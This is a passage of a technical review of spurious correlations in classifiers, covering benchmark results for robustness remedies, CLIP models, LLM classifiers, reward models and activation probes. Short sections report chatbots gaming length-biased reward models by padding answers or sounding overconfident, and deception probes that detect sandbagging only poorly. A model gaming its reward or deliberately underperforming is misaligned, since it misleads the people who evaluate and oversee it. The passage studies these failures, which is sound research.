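The main results are for the case in which no group labels are available. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, and worst-class accuracy on the validation set determines the settings. The mean worst-group accuracies were 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 63.6% for reweighting, 64.5% for Group DRO and 66.2% for DFR. CRT, a variant that refits the last layer on class-balanced data, scored 66.1%. Learning from Failure did worse than ERM, at 52.9%.

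DFR came first here but last in Delzer and Bender's study, probably because of the data rather than the method. It did poorly mainly where it had eight images per group and the network had memorised them.

Of the 6.3 points that DFR gained over ERM, 5.8 came from Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. On the other nine datasets together, DFR was hardly better than ERM. On CheXpert, sampling the classes equally often was alone enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3%, so the main problem there was class imbalance, not necessarily a spurious feature.

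To explain this, Yang and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations from three other problems, which are rare classes, rare attributes, and attributes missing from the training data. They then balanced the data either while training the representation or while fitting the last layer. Balancing for the last layer gained 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 on those with rare classes, but nothing on the other two. Balancing for the representation gained 1.1 points on datasets with rare attributes and nothing on the rest. These results support the view that standard training usually learns the core feature when the problem is a spurious correlation, but not the broader claim that its features are always good enough.

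By their classification, the problem in MultiNLI and CivilComments is imbalance, not a spurious correlation. This fits the counts in the first section. An average over the four standard benchmarks therefore combines results on different problems, and a method can raise it without reducing reliance on a spurious feature.

### Why the average usually falls

Suppose a remedy raises accuracy by g points on the minority examples and lowers it by m points on the majority. If the majority makes up a share ρ of the test data, the average changes by

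(1 − ρ)·g − ρ·m.

With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, an 18-point gain in minority accuracy raises average accuracy by only 0.9 points, while each point lost on the majority lowers it by 0.95. In Kirichenko and colleagues' results, DFR gained 18 points in worst-group accuracy and lost 3.9 points in average accuracy. If accuracy on the minority as a whole rose by 0 to 18 points, accuracy on the majority fell by about 4 to 5 points.

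Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if the correlation holds in the test data, because the background is then real evidence about the bird. In the worked example from the section on erasure, the label and the spurious attribute agree in 90% of cases. The classifier that uses both features has an average accuracy of 98.5%, and the one that uses only the core feature has 97.7%. The second classifier has the higher average once the label and the attribute agree in fewer than about 82% of cases. The better choice therefore depends on how likely the correlation is to weaken.

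A remedy can also damage the core feature or waste training data, which lowers accuracy whether or not the correlation holds. Testing on data with and without the correlation helps separate this damage from the unavoidable loss. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses three versions of each test set, with the correlation intact, absent or reversed. In its digit-recognition task, where the spurious feature was the writing style, every remedy outperformed the baseline on the reversed version, the best two by about 10%.

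Yang and colleagues' results allow a similar check because they report average accuracy both with groups in the test set's proportions and with all groups weighted equally. The table shows each method's change from ERM, in percentage points, when all methods have group labels. Yang and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, which makes all their results somewhat optimistic, including ERM's. The first row comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who weighted the average by each group's share of the training set.

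| Benchmark | Remedy | Average | Average, equal groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training proportions | DFR | −3.9 | – | +18.0 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | +4.7 | +5.4 | +9.5 |
| | Reweighting by group | +7.7 | +7.6 | +17.8 |
| | DFR | +8.2 | +9.0 | +21.9 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | −3.7 | +5.7 | +26.4 |
| | Reweighting by group | −3.2 | +5.7 | +27.1 |
| | DFR | −3.2 | +5.4 | +27.8 |
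| CivilComments | Group DRO | −3.6 | +0.8 | +6.9 |
| | Reweighting by group | −2.9 | +1.4 | +8.8 |
| | DFR | −2.1 | +0.4 | +5.9 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | +0.2 | +1.1 | +9.2 |
| | Reweighting by group | +0.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| | DFR | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| MetaShift | Group DRO | −0.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| | Reweighting by group | +0.4 | +1.3 | +3.0 |
| | DFR | −2.9 | −1.6 | +2.8 |

On Waterbirds, DFR appears to lower average accuracy by 4 points in one paper and raise it by 8 in the other. Much of the difference comes from how the papers weight the groups in that average, because bird type and background are uncorrelated in the test set's own proportions.

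On CelebA, all three remedies lower the ordinary average by 3 to 4 points and raise the equal-group average by more than 5. Accuracy falls on the common groups, but the worst group gains about eight times as much as they lose. On MetaShift, DFR lowers both averages, so it seems to make the classifier worse overall, perhaps because the validation set has only 349 images.

A-ClArC is a relative of P-ClArC that adds the spurious feature to every representation instead of removing it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that A-ClArC reduced reliance on the feature but lowered accuracy on images both with and without it. The paper proposes a rival method, however, so an independent test would be better evidence.

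### Costs that accuracy hides

A classifier can do better on a rare class by predicting it more often, but this also produces more false alarms. Precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, measures this. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues found that Group DRO lowered precision for the less precise class, which must be blond people, from 76.4% to 61.5%. Across their models, higher worst-group accuracy generally went with lower precision for the least precise class.

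The effect is much larger on MIMICNotes, where the task is to predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 18.7% to 72.6%, but average accuracy fell from 91.1% to 76.1%. The share of patients predicted to die who did die also fell, from 63% with ERM to 26% with Group DRO. Group DRO could therefore be better or worse than ERM, depending on how a hospital uses the predictions.

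DFR can also make a network's confidence match its accuracy less closely. On CelebA, the typical gap between the two grew from 3.3 points with ERM to 8.9 with DFR, but on Waterbirds it shrank.

Sometimes the remedies cost a great deal and achieve little. CXRMultisite combines chest X-rays from different hospitals, and its smallest group makes up 574 of 338,134 training images. ERM gave nearly every image the same answer, which was right 98.3% of the time and always wrong for the worst group. Reweighting, Group DRO and DFR lowered the average to between 79% and 88%, and still got only about a fifth of the worst group right. Results also varied widely between runs. (Yang and colleagues' main table lists 50.1% for ERM on this dataset, which is probably a different measure.)

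### Wrong labels and changes inside a group

Even the best Waterbirds scores are hard to interpret, because some of the birds have the wrong label. The dataset labels three land species, the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, as waterbirds. This apparently happened because the script that sorted the species searched their names for words such as "gull" and "tern", and "eastern" and "western" both contain "tern".

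With about 60 photographs per species, the mistake affects roughly 180 images, or about 7% of those labelled "waterbird". A classifier that identified every bird correctly would therefore score only about 93% on waterbirds. A classifier could score higher only by learning the wrong labels, which are also in the training set. Several methods in earlier sections reach 91% to 93% on the worst group, so at this level a higher score may not mean that a classifier relies less on the background.

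Group accuracies can also mislead if a group looks different in use than it did in training. The group "waterbirds on land" might contain ducks in fields in the training set and gulls on rooftops later. Jo and colleagues built versions of the standard benchmarks in which the minority groups change in this way. They report that existing robust methods, including Group DRO, did badly on them, while their own extension of Group DRO did better.

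The broad comparison by Yang and colleagues includes a related test, Living17, whose evaluation images show subtypes of each class that never appear in training. Worst-group accuracy was 27.7% for ERM, 26.3% for DFR and 33.1% for the best method. Equalising the known groups can't add examples of subtypes that are missing from all of them.

### When there is more than one spurious feature

The standard benchmarks each record one spurious attribute, but ordinary photographs contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that suppressing one spurious feature can make a network rely more on another.

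A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has to tell city cars from country cars, and the background and a nearby object each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other. The core feature is a noisy reading of the car itself, equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier fitted by least squares gives a weight of 0.45 to the background, 0.45 to the object and 0.10 to the car. After someone balances the backgrounds, the weight on the background is zero, but the weight on the object rises to 0.76 and the weight on the car only to 0.16. The accuracies are:

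| Misleading features | Before balancing | After balancing the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Background only | 84% | 100% |
| Object only | 84% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Once the backgrounds are balanced, a correct background can no longer outweigh a misleading object, and nothing else can either. Someone who had recorded only the backgrounds would see worst-group accuracy rise from 80% to 95% and conclude that the remedy had worked. Balancing both features would solve the problem, but only one image in 400 has both a misleading background and a misleading object, so the smallest groups would contain very few images.

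The example resembles UrbanCars, a benchmark that Li, Evtimov and colleagues built with these two spurious features. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) considers remedies that train on edited images, for instance with a new background or without a watermark. In practice, any set of edits covers only some of the spurious features, and the classifier can then rely more on the others. According to the paper, the field lacks a theory of when this happens.

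In *MiMu*'s (2025) experiments, however, a network exposed to a strong and a weak spurious feature together often did better than with the strong one alone and worse than with the weak one alone. One suggested explanation is that the network shifts some of its reliance from the strong feature to the weak one, but the paper leaves the question open.

Benchmarks designed around one feature can contain others by accident, especially when they are small. While clustering heatmaps, Delzer and Bender found that a black bar covered part of some Camelyon17 images, and that it appeared in only one class in their sample of 1,000. In CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender, which suggests that the background also predicted hair colour in that sample. They had no labels for the bar or the background, so they could not check whether a remedy that reduced reliance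 on gender or colour cast had increased reliance on either of them. Counterfactual distillation might work better in such cases, since each altered version of an image can change a different feature, but their experiments targeted only one feature at a time.

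## Do large pretrained models have the problem, and do the remedies carry over?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned their task from a dataset that contained the spurious correlation. Many people now skip that training and use a large model already trained on broad data, such as images and captions from the web. Such a model has not learned the skewed proportions of Waterbirds or CelebA, but broad data can contain the same correlations, since most web photographs of ducks probably show water too.

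### CLIP without task training

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its representation, or embedding, with those of the class descriptions. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network. They used it without task training, then with a linear classifier on its frozen embeddings, and then with an adapter, a small two-layer network that transforms the image embedding before the comparison. They trained the linear classifier and the adapter with ERM on each benchmark's own training set. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

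| Method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 36.6 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| Linear classifier | 7.9 | 93.5 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Adapter | 60.8 | 96.0 | 36.1 | 94.2 |

The Waterbirds averages apparently weight each group by its share of the training set. Every group makes up at least 11% of the test set, so if the groups were weighted by their test-set shares, a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% would keep the average below 90%.

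The pretrained model alone had a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and a small one on CelebA. Adding the linear classifier raised average accuracy on both datasets but lowered worst-group accuracy, because the classifier learned each benchmark's correlations from the training set. On CelebA, it would also have learned that blond people are rare. A little training on skewed data can therefore make a pretrained model less robust.

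Zhang and Ré attribute the poor results to differences between groups that place the embeddings of same-class images far apart. Their contrastive adapter brings these embeddings closer together with a contrastive loss, as Correct-n-Contrast does, and needs no group labels in training. Across nine benchmarks, it raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56 points over CLIP-style models without task training. The number of parameters trained was at most 0.3% of the number in the original model. The frozen embeddings must therefore have contained much of the core feature, as in the work on last-layer retraining.

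### Newer and larger models

Some newer models do well without any task training. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public CLIP-like models. The best reached 89.2% on the worst CelebA group, about the same as Group DRO's 88.9% in the original experiments. It also reached 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars, the benchmark with two spurious features.

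A model's general accuracy is a poor guide to its worst-group accuracy. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Across all the models, the number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41.

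When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars on average. But the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and the smaller in 13, so increasing size doesn't seem to consistently help or hurt.

The evidence on data quality is also mixed. Models trained on a curated dataset called DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to curation alone, but DFNDR-2B also includes training information produced by other models. Models trained on DFN-2B, which uses the same filtering approach without that addition, averaged 62.8%. In another pair of datasets with a billion examples each, models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA they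 averaged 81.1% with filtering and 52.7% without it.

### Models that answer questions about images

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations in models that answer questions about images. They started from GPT-4o's mistakes on standard tests and picked out those that seemed to come from a misleading feature. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say the weather is rainy when the image shows the sun shining. To check each case, they generated images with and without the feature. They kept the case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 points.

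This left 124 cases. OpenAI's o3 answered 29.0% of the original questions correctly, 50.0% of those about generated images with the misleading feature, and 85.5% of ordinary questions. All 15 models tested, which date from mid-2025 or earlier, showed a similar pattern. These results suggest that different models share many of the same weaknesses. They don't suggest that such mistakes are common, since GPT-4o had answered 55,911 questions and human reviewers attributed only 194 of its mistakes to a spurious feature.

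Prompting the models to describe any misleading features and then answer without relying on them improved their accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original 124 questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and two smaller models gained about 14 percentage points each. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than two points.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After training on generated images with misleading features, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on correlations that were not in its fine-tuning data, though this test had only about 25 questions. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Every fine-tuning image contained a tempting wrong answer, so the model may have partly learned to avoid the obvious answer. With ordinary questions mixed into the fine-tuning data, it scored 64.8% on the misleading questions and 74.5% on the ordinary ones.

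### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a text if the prompt asks a question with a fixed set of answers. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They then changed a single gender word and left the clinical evidence as it was. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and changed most often for hypertension.

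Here, changing the prompt caused more mistakes than it corrected. An instruction to use only clinical findings corrected 12.9% of the wrong answers but made 2.8% of the right ones wrong. Because the model had originally given nearly seven times as many right answers as wrong ones, the net effect was 126 more mistakes. Asking the model to reason step by step made 47.5% of the right answers wrong. Some of those errors may be due to formatting, because the researchers counted any reply that matched none of the options as wrong.

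Sakib and colleagues' own method adjusts the answer using the model's internal activations. At each layer, it calculates the margin m, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". It then compares m_early, from the layer where one answer first clearly leads, with m_late, from the last layer:

- If the two margins have opposite signs, it leaves the answer alone.
- If they agree and the size of the margin has grown by more than a threshold, it adds 2α·m_early to the final margin, where α sets the strength of the correction. This reinforces the early preference.
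- If they agree but the margin has not grown enough, it subtracts 2α·m_early when the early preference was "yes" and does nothing when it was "no".

The last rule reflects the finding that, among answers with little growth, margins grew less for wrong answers than for right ones. The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. These figures and the other results imply that accuracy rose only from about 87% to 88%. The share of hypertension answers that changed with the gender word fell from 53.5% to 38.0%, which means much of the reliance on that word remained.

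Fine-tuned language models can also rely on spurious features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested BERT and RoBERTa, both small by current standards, after fine-tuning them on MultiNLI. A larger language model proposed surface patterns, such as the presence of a negation word, and wrote a short program to detect each one. The researchers kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. They then had a language model edit sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed.

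BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The patterns included negation and word overlap between the two sentences. RoBERTa did not use the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used, so a model does not necessarily rely on a correlation in its training data.

The computer tests can also supply group labels, which Ravuru and Srivastava used to balance data for last-layer retraining. This raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is often misleading. On CivilComments, it matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues got with human group labels. On a sentiment task, the procedure found no pattern that the model relied on, and balancing the data anyway did not help.

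The results for other kinds of fine-tuning are less uniform. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three training methods on artificial tasks in which a spurious feature affected 10% or 90% of the data. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no training method was best in every case.

### Answer length in reward models

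Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which gives each answer a score r meant to reflect how much people would like it. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has chosen one and rejected the other. It estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A reward model is trained with the usual two-class cross-entropy loss, where the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so it can learn spurious features just as any other classifier can.

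Length is the best-known example. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 60% of the training pairs, perhaps because longer answers are often more complete. A reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would minimise its loss by scoring that answer log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. A chatbot trained to maximise this score can then raise it by padding its answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from this kind of training.

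One remedy is to add pairs in which the longer answer loses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this as follows:

1. Find training pairs in which neither answer is wordy.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it wordier, changing as little else as possible.
3. Add the new pair to the data, with the original chosen answer still preferred.
4. Mix in ordinary examples and fine-tune the reward model.

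They tested the result on 100 questions, each with a plain answer and a padded one, and compared the reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. For length, disagreement with people fell by only 3.4 percentage points, or about three questions. The same procedure reduced disagreement much more for jargon (17.1 points) and vagueness (22.8 points), and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. For list formatting, where the original models had agreed well with people, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

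Correcting for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models would choose a correct answer to a school maths problem over an incorrect one. The correct answer was either concise (about 170 words) or verbose (about 480). An older model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was verbose.

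Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of error without retraining. They averaged the difference between the reward model's representations of verbose and concise correct answers, then projected that direction out of the representations before the model computed its final score. Because both versions were correct, the direction should contain little information about correctness, as with within-class erasure. Projection also worked for expressions of uncertainty, but not for flattery or the writing styles of particular models.

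Even a successful correction for length can leave other problems or create new ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty on the number of tokens in its answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The researchers conclude that once longer answers no longer earned a higher reward, training pushed the chatbot towards confident answers, which the reward model also scored highly. This resembles the shift from relying on backgrounds to relying on nearby objects in UrbanCars. However, the penalty may also have lowered accuracy directly by discouraging useful detail.

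### Spurious cues in activation probes

Researchers also train linear probes on a language model's activations to detect behaviour such as deception. The language model stays frozen, but the probe is a new classifier and can learn spurious features from its own training set.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in role-playing scenarios. They then tested it on two datasets about insider trading, where its AUC was 0.874 and 0.706, and on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), where its AUC was 0.606. Probes trained on each of these datasets did much better, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception.

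To find out where the original probe went wrong, Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. A language model looked at the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described what set them apart, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. The researchers kept the 19 components with the highest ratings and retrained the probe on those, still using only the role-playing data. These are the AUCs on the two harder datasets:

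| Probe | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using labels from the test domain | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test domain | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing components from their descriptions therefore worked well for insider trading but not for sandbagging. Keeping the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help, and those components seemed to reflect surface features of the role-playing data. That interpretation rests on the language model's descriptions, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether changing the suspected features changed the probe's output.

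Other probes show similar weaknesses. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier probes for true statements failed on simple negations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. The best threshold also differed between datasets, so users would need to reset the threshold on their own data.

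### What is possible without retraining or the training data

The available remedies depend on how much of the model a user can access. Someone who can download the weights can project out a direction, as Fein and colleagues did, or ablate internal units. Ablation in CLIP gave only small gains on Waterbirds, however. Sakib and colleagues' correction also needs access to every layer.

If the provider supplies only embeddings, a user can still train a new last layer or a contrastive adapter, or erase a feature from the embeddings. These methods need labelled examples of the user's task, but not the model's training data. The examples for a new last layer should be balanced by group, because an ordinary linear classifier trained on skewed data made CLIP much worse on the worst group. For CLIP-style models, a user can also correct the scores without task training. *Density-Aware Translation of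 Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) does this with text descriptions of the groups, and reports better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds than uncorrected CLIP.

Users who receive only the model's answers can change the prompt or choose another model. The same kind of warning that helped GPT-4o with misleading images made Llama's clinical answers worse, so a new prompt needs testing on labelled examples from every group. Users can also compare models on these examples, and the choice of model may matter more than the prompt, since results on UrbanCars varied widely. Without labels, users can still swap the suspect word, as Sakib and colleagues did, and have a person review the cases where the answer changes.
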